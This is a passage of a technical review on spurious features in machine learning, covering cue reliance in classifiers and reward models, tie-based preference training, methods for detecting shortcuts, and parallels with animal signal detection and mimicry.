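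Lying may rank low partly because a passage counted as a lie if it contained even one false claim, while leetspeak affects every word. But lying remained weak when every sentence was false. One classifier was fine-tuned on data in which emotional tone and lying were confounded. For the passage about clockwork tides, the flat tone outweighed the falsehoods, and the classifier favored "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or about 270 to 1.

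Under fine-tuning, all these features were stronger in the larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, though only harmful advice was much stronger. Naming the intended feature also worked well for all of them, including lying. The gains for probes were generally smaller. For a feature like lying, fine-tuning a large model with an explicit instruction therefore looks safer than training a probe on the same flawed data.

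The study has clear weaknesses, which its author acknowledges. AI systems did most of the coding, and the author checked the results mainly by reading the write-ups and reproducing the headline numbers, without reviewing the code in detail. The author puts the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%, thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and worries most about the generated passages.

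The ratings also have limits. With six correlated features and six classes, probes and fine-tuning agreed less well, so a ranking based on comparing two features at a time may not hold when there are more features and classes. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every input the same answer. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used.

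### Spurious cues in reward models

Developers also use language models as reward models, which learn from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer. They then train another model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists length, an agreeable tone and sycophancy among the cues that reward models exploit because they correlate with people's choices. In the feature-strength study, reward models trained on preferences in which quality and style varied together showed the same ranking of features as the classifiers.

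A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed both methods for models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. The loss on a pair is the logistic loss from earlier sections, where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

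Let c be the preferred response's lead over the other in a core feature such as accuracy, and s its lead in a spurious feature such as length. With unlimited data and small margins, the weight on the spurious feature is proportional to

avg(c²) avg(s) − avg(cs) avg(c).

According to the theorem, this weight is generally nonzero if preferred responses are longer on average or if length correlates with accuracy. Because the formula contains only averages over the training distribution, more data from the same distribution cannot remove the reliance on length.

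A spurious feature gets weight only if it helps predict the preferred response beyond what a weighted sum of the core features can. Suppose that length (s) always equals half of accuracy (c) plus unrelated noise. Then avg(s) is half of avg(c), avg(cs) is half of avg(c²), and the two terms cancel, so the model gives length no weight even though length correlates with both accuracy and people's choices. In real preference data, spurious features probably often meet the condition for getting weight, because no model represents quality perfectly.

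### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the data, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. The developer randomly labels one response in each tie as preferred and leaves the loss function unchanged.

Random labels on ties train the model to score the two responses equally. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a tie 2 points higher. If that response is labelled better, the pair contributes 0.12 to the gradient in favour of length, but if the shorter one is labelled better, the pair contributes 0.88 against. On average, training therefore lowers the weight on length until the two scores are equal. The weights on core features do not change directly, because the two responses do not differ in them.

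The theorem on ties shows that, under a further technical condition, they reduce spurious reliance in these models. In a simple case with the same variation in every spurious direction, ties shrink the spurious weights to at most a fraction

α / (α + (1 − α)r)

of their former size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs and r is the variance of the spurious differences in ties relative to ordinary pairs. If 30% of the pairs are ties and r is 1, the fraction is 0.70. If r is 5, it is 0.32, so ties with large spurious differences help much more.

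A small neural network trained on artificial preferences behaved as the theory suggests. Its accuracy was about 25% on test data with the spurious correlations reversed, and increasing the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs did not help. Accuracy reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Details such as building age and lobby size did not, but they correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data. When the researchers included ties, which were pairs of hotels only approximately equal in quality, these made up 30% of the data.

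| Training data | Accuracy with the training correlation | Accuracy with no correlation | Accuracy with the correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with little spurious contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties with strong spurious contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, but that cannot explain the difference between the two kinds of tie, since both sets were the same size. Even with the best ties, the models probably still relied somewhat on the irrelevant details, because a model that ignored them should do about equally well on all three tests. Adding more ties had diminishing returns. In a separate series of runs, accuracy with the correlation reversed rose by 11.4 points when ties made up a tenth of the data, and by another 10.9 points when they made up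 half.

Some ties can even increase reliance on spurious features. For example, a model might reward both length and emojis, and be trained on a tie in which one response is much longer and the other has slightly more emojis. Training brings the two scores closer together, partly by lowering the weight on length and partly by raising the weight on emojis. If most responses differ more in emojis than in length, overall reliance may increase.

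Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derived a formula for each tie's effect on reliance. They also found a substitute that needs less computation, which is to train first on ordinary pairs and then choose the ties on which the model has the strongest preference. On a version of the hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, the preferred response was always the safe one and usually had more emojis. The corresponding accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%.

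*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first of these papers, describes two advantages of ties over counterexamples. A developer has to know which spurious feature to oppose in order to build a counterexample, but a varied set of ties can weaken features that nobody has identified. Too many counterexamples can also make a model averse to the spurious feature, whereas ties stop changing the model once it is indifferent.

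The main difficulty is knowing that two responses are equally good. A commenter on the post pointed out that a developer can't observe true quality, only a judge's opinion of it. Training on ties declared by a careful judge can reduce a model's reliance on whatever impresses a hasty judge, but, as the reply concedes, it can't correct the careful judge's own errors. Neither paper offers a reliable way to construct ties at scale, and all their experiments used data in which the researchers had planted the spurious features. No one has yet tested whether ties would reduce sycophancy or a preference for long answers in ordinary preference data.

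## How spurious features are detected

In the experiments on ties, researchers planted the spurious cues themselves, so they knew what to look for. A developer with an ordinary dataset has to find the cue first and then work out what the network does with it. Detection methods can support four claims: that a cue predicts the label in the data, that the network encodes it, that the output relies on it, or that this reliance causes errors in deployment. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next.

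### Cues in the data

The first claim can be tested without a network. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched for shortcuts in encrypted internet traffic, where a classifier has to identify, for example, which application sent a packet from its headers and timing. They extract every field of every packet and compute its mutual information with the label, which is the number of bits by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. Fields with many possible values can score well by chance, so they adjust the score to

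(I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E),

where I is the mutual information, E is its expected value under random shuffling, and H is the uncertainty in the field or the label. A score of 0 is chance level, and the maximum is 1. A person then looks through the top-ranked fields for ones with no real connection to the task, such as checksums and hardware identifiers.

In the bird example, the background would score 0.71 and the shape 0.53. Both clearly predict the label, but the scores don't show which is spurious or which a network would use.

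Wang and colleagues argue that a shortcut must share some information with the label, so a high score is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be a shortcut. This requirement applies to the shortcut as a whole, not to each field in it. In the XOR task, for example, the label matches the product of two fields that are each +1 or −1, and each field alone can score zero.

A network can also fail to rely on a cue that is strongly associated with a label in the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used odds ratios to measure associations in MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. An odds ratio is the odds of a label when the cue is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The odds ratio for the word "never" and the label "contradiction" is 2.86. The combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10, but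 neither of the two networks they tested relied on it.

### What a linear probe can show

A researcher can test whether a network encodes the background by training a linear probe on photographs with known backgrounds. The background and the bird must be independent in these photographs. If they matched 95% of the time, the probe could predict the background with 95% accuracy even if the network encoded only the bird.

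A successful probe does not show that the network relies on the feature, because the probe learns its own weights. Suppose one unit in the last hidden layer encodes the bird, another encodes the background, and the output layer gives the background unit a weight of zero. A probe can read the background perfectly, even though changing the background cannot change the output. The parity networks of Qiu and colleagues were close to this state after last-layer retraining on balanced data. Hermann and Lampinen even used probes to decode colour from untrained networks.

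A probe can fail even when the network encodes the feature. The network may encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect, such as the product of two units' activations, which later layers can still compute. The probe may also have too few training examples, or averaging the activations may dilute a brief cue.

A probe's failure at the last hidden layer is more informative, because the output is a weighted sum of that layer's units. If a water background consistently raised the "waterbird" score, the output weights would work as a crude probe for water, so a well-fitted probe should detect water to some degree. The probe could still miss a background that raised the score for some birds and lowered it for others.

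### Inspecting the components behind an output

Researchers can get closer to identifying which features a network relies on by examining only the internal activity that contributes to its output. In most image networks, each neuron in the last hidden layer contributes its activation times a weight to a class's score, which is the sum of these contributions. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) ranked the neurons for each class by their average contribution and took the top five. They used an adversarially trained network, whose neurons tend to respond to things people can recognize.

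For each neuron, crowd workers saw the five images that activated it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate it more. They judged whether the neuron responded to the object itself or to something else. Across 232 ImageNet classes, they judged 160 of 1,160 class-neuron pairs to be spurious. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 of 5,000 pairs to be spurious, spread over 357 classes.

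Singla and Feizi then tested whether an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on the same features by adding noise to the highlighted regions. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise on a spurious region such as the water lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on a core region such as the head lowered it by at most 4.6. Across classes, noise lowered accuracy about as much in spurious regions as in core ones.

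That overall result seems to depend on how the researchers drew the regions. Singla and colleagues showed that a spurious region could also cover much of the object. They enlarged the core regions and added noise either inside or outside them. ResNet-50 then lost 34.6 points with noise inside the core regions and 7.7 with noise outside, although the images also differed from those in the first study.

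Neuhaus and colleagues, whose spurious ImageNet features came up in the first section, searched for combinations of neurons instead. Neuhaus and colleagues represent each training image of a class by the list of its neurons' contributions to the class score. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these lists vary most. The class score for an image x becomes

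score(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …,

where each α is the contribution of one component. Components tend to pick out subgroups of images, such as the 15% of hummingbird photographs that show a whole bird feeder.

To see what a component responds to, researchers start from a plain grey image and alter it to make the component's α as large as possible. If the result looks like a feeder with no bird, and the network classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that prediction. One person took about 45 seconds per class to check ten components, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person reviewed the 337 components suspected of being spurious and rejected 15.

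PCA has an advantage over ranking single neurons because its components capture different kinds of variation. In another adversarially trained network, the five top neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar images and missed the feeder, while the top five components included it. Both methods depend on people recognizing what they see. Singla and Feizi warn that their approach may miss cues with no particular location in the image, such as gender and race.

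### Testing examples where cue and label conflict

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a suspected cue is to change the cue, keep the rest of the example fixed, and measure how much the output changes. When researchers cannot edit the examples cleanly, they can compare the classifier's performance on natural examples where the cue and the label agree with its performance on those where they disagree.

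Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a test of the second kind. For each of 100 spurious features, it has 75 photographs that show the feature without the object. The score is the chance that a network gives a higher class probability to a random photograph of the real object than to one of these photographs without it, averaged over the 100 classes. A network that ignored the spurious features should score close to 1. Neuhaus and colleagues also tried removing the positive contributions of the spurious components from each class score, without retraining the network.

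| Network | Training images | Score | Score after removing spurious components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset in which some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, have their own classes. Pretraining on it reduced the reliance on spurious features but did not eliminate it.

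Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks misclassified it, so these scores do not measure how often a network fails on feeders in general. The photographs are difficult cases, especially for those four networks, which include the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that scored lowest.

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) took images that developers already have and sorted each class by the average standardized activation of its spurious neurons. For otters, this put those in water at one end and those on land at the other. They then measured the accuracy of 89 networks on the ten validation images at each end. Averaged over the 357 classes, every network's accuracy was 10 to 30 percentage points lower when the cue was absent.

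The gaps varied much more between classes than between networks, and the gaps across classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that reliance on spurious features depends far more on what a network is trained on than on how it is trained. However, some of the agreement between networks could come from photographs that are hard for other reasons. An otter on land may also be partly hidden or in an unusual pose, which would make it hard for every network to recognize even if none of them used the water as a cue.

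All these tests require the researcher to already suspect a particular feature. A researcher who has not thought of bird feeders, for example, cannot collect photographs of feeders without birds. The inspection methods above are mainly useful for suggesting features to test.

### The limits of heatmaps

Heatmaps seem to remove the need to guess the spurious feature in advance. They colour each part of an image by its apparent influence on the output, so a user might notice colour on a part that should not matter. Saliency maps calculate this influence from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Grad-CAM uses the activity of a late layer and gives a coarser map.

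Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used networks that verifiably relied on planted cues to test heatmaps, explanations based on human concepts, and explanations based on influential training examples. None was effective when the user did not know the cue in advance, and all worked especially badly for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also point to a cue in networks that did not rely on it.

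*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a common way to score them. But false alarms remain a concern. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes studies of watermarks and image lightness, concludes that explanations are driven by how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows heatmaps working under favourable conditions. A network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile", and was right on 98.0% of test images with the square and 63.0% without it. The exercise could measure how often the hottest point of a heatmap fell inside the square only because its author knew where the square was. On images with the square, this happened 96% of the time for saliency maps and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without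 it, the hottest point still fell in that corner 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. A user who did not know about the square would have seen these maps highlight an ordinary patch of background.

A single heatmap can also miss a cue that a network uses only on some images, so researchers have begun to combine heatmaps from many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful segments and summarizes in tables how much each kind of segment matters. The tables revealed reliance on cues that hardly affected accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks blocks of an image by importance and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between networks. Unlike the segment tables, this method doesn't need named objects, but it locates a cue without identifying it.

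Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, used a single number to detect shortcuts. They averaged the gradient at each time point over all examples of a class, then calculated the largest point's share of the total. A share above 0.15 counted as a shortcut. To test the method, they planted a spike at the first time point of every training example in one class. The spike clearly harmed the network on 24 of 40 datasets. The method flagged a shortcut on 19 of these 24 and none on the unaltered versions.

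The method raised no false alarms on unaltered datasets, but the margin was narrow, as the highest score was 0.146. The method also suits the planted spike unusually well. A cue that appeared at different times in different examples would spread its gradient over many points, and a core feature confined to one moment could trigger a false alarm.

### Automatic discovery followed by intervention

UNMASK uses a language model to propose possible cues, so nobody has to suspect one in advance. The model is given training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline keeps patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label.

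The last step is an intervention in which a language model rewrites each example to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The line of code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's average probability for the associated label falls by enough, the classifier counts as relying on the pattern.

On MultiNLI, the search found ten patterns, including several kinds of word overlap between the two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. Three patterns associated with contradictions affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Analyzing the data alone could not have shown this difference.

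The researchers audited 100 of the rewrites, and 94 preserved the correct label. But when an example contained several of the patterns, the rewrite removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes.

As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to film reviews. It found words with average odds ratios of about 5, but none of the 13 it could test passed the intervention. They consider this correct, since words that express sentiment are what the task is about. The result also shows that the test is narrow, because a rewrite that preserves a review's sentiment probably replaces one favourable word with another. A classifier could therefore depend heavily on favourable words in general without depending on any particular one.

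The lines of code can also define groups for last-layer retraining. Retraining this way raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, built a similar pipeline for sound. They trained networks to recognize five kinds of sound, and for each kind made a dataset in which every example also contained a second sound, such as laughter during applause. To find out which shortcuts the networks had learned, they tested each network on recordings with and without the second sound. Four of the five did significantly worse without it.

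These recordings also differ in other ways, so subtracting the same difference measured in a network trained without the second sound gives a fairer estimate. Each score below is the mean of two accuracies, one on the target sound and one on all other sounds.

| Target and added sound | Advantage from the added sound, network trained with it | Same comparison, network trained without it | Difference |
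|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.075 | −0.098 | 0.173 |
| Bird and wind | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| Car and male speech | 0.130 | 0.006 | 0.124 |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.268 | 0.000 | 0.268 |
| Dog and clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | 0.029 |

Almost half of the apparent effect of wind seems to come from those bird recordings being easier to classify. The four shortcuts are still distinguishable from the clock, although each underlying score has a margin of error of about 0.06.

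The pipeline silences short segments of a recording to find which ones most affect the output, and keeps the top tenth. Six audio-language models describe the remaining audio, and a text model extracts recurring concepts from their descriptions of 30 recordings per class. The pipeline keeps a concept if at least three models produced it. It clearly identified laughter, male speech and female speech, though it called female speech just "speaking". For wind, it gave only "continuous sound". One model had named the wind correctly, but the vote removed its answer.

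Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the pipeline never named an added sound that the network had not learned to use. But its output also included "beep" and "explosion" for applause, and "sneezing" for dogs. The researchers knew which cue they had planted, so they could dismiss some of these as errors by the audio models, but a developer would have to investigate each one. Silencing segments also cannot separate two sounds that occur at once.

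### Flagging examples instead of naming cues

Other methods find counterexamples without identifying the cue. The simplest trains a first network briefly and flags the examples it misclassifies. If that network classifies by background in the bird example, it misclassifies exactly the 50 counterexamples in every 1,000 photographs. A second network can then be trained with extra weight on those examples.

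Using a network's errors to find counterexamples works only if the network learns the spurious feature well before the core one. In the staircase task of Qiu and colleagues, networks learned both together. Suppose a network correctly classifies 98% of 950 majority photographs and 60% of 50 counterexamples. Its errors then include 19 majority photographs and only 20 of the 50 counterexamples. Mislabelled and blurred photographs can also be mistaken for counterexamples. There may also be too few errors to use. Ravuru and Srivastava had to leave out one such method, Just Train Twice, on CivilComments because BERT's error rate was only about 3%.

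Another difficulty is that developers typically use group labels to decide when to stop training the first network, although these methods are supposed to make such labels unnecessary. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed perturbation to every training input after training has finished and flags the inputs whose predicted class changes. The predicted class changes far more often for counterexamples than for majority examples. Upweighting or otherwise rebalancing by these flags raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known.

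The minimum-norm example from earlier shows why this can work. A counterexample's margin becomes negative when a perturbation destroys more than half of its memorized noise, while majority examples keep their margin as long as the shortcut survives. By the same reasoning, the method should flag any other example the network has memorized, including mislabelled ones.

### Whether a detected feature does harm

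Showing that a network relies on a feature is not enough to decide whether to remove it. In the bird example, switching from background to shape lowers the average error only if more than 10% of the photographs in deployment have a misleading background, and tests on the network alone can't determine what share of them do.

Singla and colleagues found that spurious features can help as well as hurt. For 324 ImageNet classes, they compared images that a network wrongly assigned to the class with images it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, so the spurious features were probably causing the errors. In 17 classes, the opposite was true, and the spurious features helped to distinguish images that belonged to the class from those that didn't. In one photograph, a flame helped the network recognize a matchstick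 that was mostly outside the frame. In another, a cloudy sky led the network to call a fireboat an airship. Singla and colleagues warn against removing spurious features completely without considering each class.

A spurious cue can even lower accuracy on the class it is associated with. In 15.7% of the classes that Moayeri and colleagues studied, networks did worse on images where the cue was strong. For "car wheel", whose spurious cue is the body of a car, accuracy was 54.2% lower on these images, because the car body is also a core feature of several car classes. Some of the errors are due to ambiguous labels, since many of these images show a whole car and could reasonably be labeled as either a wheel or a car.

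Removing a cue can also move errors from one group of examples to another. Ravuru and Srivastava tested a debiasing method on CivilComments that trains a small model on the cues alongside the main one, and compared using their patterns as cues with using a list of single words. With the patterns, the classifier was more accurate than with single words on harmless comments that mentioned each of eight identity groups, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. They attribute this to stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.

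### Cues that nobody suspects

Some methods can find cues that their users did not anticipate. In CelebA, where users had mostly worried about sex as the spurious feature, Moayeri and colleagues found signs that networks could associate brown skin with brown hair. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for unexpected associations in models that retrieve images to match a text query. Its candidates for the concept "person" in a collection of emotional photographs included white shirts, young girls and smiling. On average, the features it found predicted which images would rank in the top 5% with a score of 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. This shows a strong association with the model's output, but changing a shirt's colour would better test whether the model relies on it.

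These discoveries were possible because the cues varied. For example, only some of the people in the photographs wore white shirts. No method yet deals well with a cue that nobody suspects and that never varies independently of the label in the available data.

Suppose every waterbird in the developer's photographs is on water and every landbird is on land. A network that classifies by background makes no errors on these photographs, so there are no counterexamples to flag. The background and the true class have the same mutual information with the label, and a probe for the background could be detecting the bird instead. Neural PCA may also miss the water, because it analyses how images of a class differ from their average, and a cue equally strong in all of them does not contribute to those differences. Ranking neurons by their average contribution could still reveal the water, but a person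 would have to recognize it as irrelevant.

A language model might propose the background as a cue from general knowledge, but only in a form the method can test. UNMASK, for instance, cannot represent topic or style because its cues must fit in a line of code. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK's search to one set of preference data, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived. They could not tell whether the data had no surface cues or only cues that code could not express.

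Testing a classifier on data from a new source can reveal that it relies on a spurious feature, even when nobody knows which feature it is. The pneumonia network, for example, scored lower on images from Indiana, which was reason enough to investigate.

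## What evolved detectors share with trained ones

Animals also have to classify what they sense, for example as a predator or a harmless noise, using cues that sometimes mislead. Like trained networks, they often rely on one conspicuous cue and fail when their surroundings change. The resemblance is weaker in how much harm errors do and how much effort it takes to use better cues.

### How much evidence a detector needs

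Signal detection theory describes a detector that receives a single number, such as the loudness of a noise behind a bush. Predators tend to make louder noises than mice, but the ranges overlap. An animal that flees from every noise above some threshold will therefore sometimes flee from a mouse (a false alarm) and sometimes stay put when there is a predator (a miss). A lower threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms.

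The best threshold depends on what the errors cost. Suppose that fleeing costs 200 units of energy and always works, while staying near a predator costs 20,000. If the probability of a predator is p, staying costs 20,000p on average, so the animal should flee whenever p is above 1%. In general, it should respond when

p > (cost of responding) / (harm avoided).

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this rule to explain why coughing, vomiting, pain and panic so often occur when there is no danger. Like a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast, an unnecessary response does little harm compared with the harm that a needed one prevents. Because false alarms are so common, doctors can usually suppress these responses safely, although suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

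Nesse's example has the same ratio of costs, 100 calories to 10,000, and concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms. That is true only of noises right at the threshold, because louder ones are more likely to come from a predator. The overall share depends on how common predators are and how well loudness distinguishes them. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) models this with two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless noises and one for predators. If their averages are two standard deviations apart, the costs of 200 and 20,000 give these results:

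| Share of noises that come from predators | Harmless noises that trigger flight | Predators missed | Flights that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.05% | 47% |
| 10% | 58% | 1.4% | 84% |
| 1% | 16% | 16% | 95% |

Experience also moves the threshold. Animals stop reacting to a cue that repeatedly proves harmless, and react more readily after a narrow escape. Nesse suggests that panic disorder may be a failure of this adjustment, in which a false alarm lowers the threshold as a real danger would, making the next false alarm more likely.

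### Biased beliefs and biased actions

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, applied the same reasoning to human judgement. They argue that if one kind of error was more harmful than the other during human evolution, natural selection should have biased minds towards the less harmful error, even if this increased the total number of errors. They predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because missing a chance to reproduce was worse than being rejected. They also predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because being abandoned with a child was worse than a delay in reproducing.

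In their first study, of 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. These ratings don't show which sex was right. Men also saw more sexual interest than women did in behaviour such as smiling at someone at a party (3.70 against 3.39). But the gap was about the same whether a man or a woman was smiling, so the result could equally mean that men see more sexual interest in everyone.

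*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extended the theory to many other biases and derived it from signal detection theory. In one example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as a needless retreat. A person should then treat an object as a snake even if its appearance is five times as common among sticks as among snakes. Since sticks are also nine times as common, such an object is a stick 45 times out of 46.

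That calculation shows when to step back but not what to believe, and McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that the theory confuses the two. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true, so any cautious action counts as a biased belief. But suppose a man knows that 2% of women would welcome his advances, and a 1% chance is enough to make an approach worthwhile. He will approach every woman he meets and be turned down 98% of the time, even though his belief about his chances is correct.

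It is often impossible to distinguish the two kinds of bias by behaviour alone. An animal that judges the odds accurately and flees whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 1% will flee from exactly the same noises as one that overestimates the odds 99-fold and flees when a predator seems more likely than not. Having both biases would be wasteful, because the animal would flee even when the true odds of a predator were as low as 1 to 9,801, losing 200 units to avoid an average loss of about 2.

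McKay and Efferson conclude that biased beliefs can be adaptive only if something prevents accurate ones, such as the resources needed for the neural circuitry. *The evolution of error*, a reply by Johnson, Blumstein, Haselton and colleagues (2013), accepts that constraints matter. It suggests that a biased belief might take fewer resources to produce, be faster to use or evolve more easily from existing machinery. Natural selection might also get stuck on a biased belief because every small change would reduce fitness. These explanations are plausible, but the reply doesn't measure any of them.

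A classifier's developer can likewise bias either the classifier's decisions or the probabilities behind them. Lowering the decision threshold after training leaves the network's probabilities accurate, whereas weighting errors on one class more heavily during training inflates the odds that the network assigns to that class. Unlike with an evolved detector, the developer can read the probabilities and compare them with outcomes.

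### Responding to one part of an object

Signal detection theory takes the detector's input as given, so it can explain how readily an impala flees from a loud noise, but not why the impala uses loudness rather than pitch. Research on which cues animals use began by presenting them with simple dummies.

*Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviews evidence that innate behaviour responds to a few "sign stimuli" and ignores everything else the animal senses. Male sticklebacks, a small fish, have red bellies in spring and attack other males that enter their territory. In tests in more than 20 territories, they attacked crude models with red undersides much more intensely than models without red, even realistic ones. Robins attacked a bundle of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

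These experiments test reliance in the sense used for networks, and they show that an animal can rely on a feature for one response and not for another. A dummy's shape made no difference to whether a male stickleback attacked it. But males courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly, like that of a female full of eggs, and showed little interest in a real dead stickleback with a normal belly.

Experience can make such a detector more selective. A male cichlid fish raised in isolation courted objects as simple as a silvery ball, while males raised normally never courted any model, however accurate. Tinbergen attributes the difference to learning. The normal males had presumably met many silvery things that were not females, which would act like counterexamples in a training set.

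Some artificial objects, which biologists call supernormal stimuli, produce a stronger response than the real thing. In 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that newly hatched gull chicks peck more at a thin red rod with white stripes near its end than at a parent's bill. The bell-curve model suggests how this could happen. If harmless noises have an average loudness of 0 and predators an average of 2, a noise of loudness x multiplies the odds of a predator by e^(2x−2). That factor is about 7 at loudness 2, the predator average, and about 22,000 at loudness 6, which is louder than either source would ordinarily be. A detector that used the same rule to tell bills from other objects would respond most strongly to something redder and thinner than any bill.

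The images that Neuhaus and colleagues generated by maximizing one component of a class score are similar to the rod, because they can get a confident classification without resembling any training photograph. But Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that the chicks' preference for the rod was an adaptation to the angle at which they see the bill. If so, the rod may match their usual view of the bill rather than exaggerate it.

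### Evolutionary traps

An evolutionary trap occurs when a change in the environment makes a long-reliable cue harmful. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that male Australian jewel beetles tried to mate with beer bottles. The females are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples, and the bottles were also brown, with rows of small bumps near the base. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), the two biologists put four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the biologists removed it.

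Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour of the glass and the reflections from the bumps attracted the males. Testing this would require bottles with only one of the two features. KUNC reports, without naming a source, that the beetles lost interest after brewers switched to smooth glass, which would suggest that the bumps mattered.

Before there were bottles, the males' rule probably almost never failed, so there was little selection for a more discriminating one. The rule is like one learned by a network trained only on photographs in which every waterbird is on water, because nothing in the males' past could have shown that the cue was unreliable.

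The same kind of failure can happen inside the body. When blood pressure drops, the kidneys retain fluid, which helps if the cause is dehydration. Nesse points out that heart failure also lowers blood pressure, and the extra fluid then makes the heart failure worse. Dehydration was by far the more common cause in the past, so patients with heart failure are like the minority group in a dataset.

### Salience and poor mimicry

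Many harmless insects resemble wasps, which protects them from predators, but some of the resemblances are poor, even though one would expect natural selection to keep improving them. In *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, Kazemi and colleagues (2014) proposed that predators learn one salient trait (one that is especially easy to learn about) and largely ignore the others. The ignored traits then have little effect on a mimic's survival.

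In one experiment, blue tits learned to avoid one kind of artificial prey that differed from the others in colour, pattern and shape. They then avoided mimics that shared only its colour about as much as perfect mimics. Mimics that shared only its pattern or only its shape got no protection. The birds could learn each trait when it was the only one that differed, but they learned colour faster.

Psychologists call this effect overshadowing. A standard model of conditioning, published by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, explains it by having all the cues share one error. In simplified form, each trial changes the strength V of every cue that is present by

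ΔV = α × (outcome − total strength of all the cues present),

where α reflects the cue's salience. Once colour predicts the outcome well, the error is small and the other cues stop gaining strength. If colour is eight times as salient as pattern and as shape, it ends up with 80% of the total and the others with 10% each. The rule is gradient descent on squared error for a model with one layer of weights, and the competition is the same as in gradient starvation.

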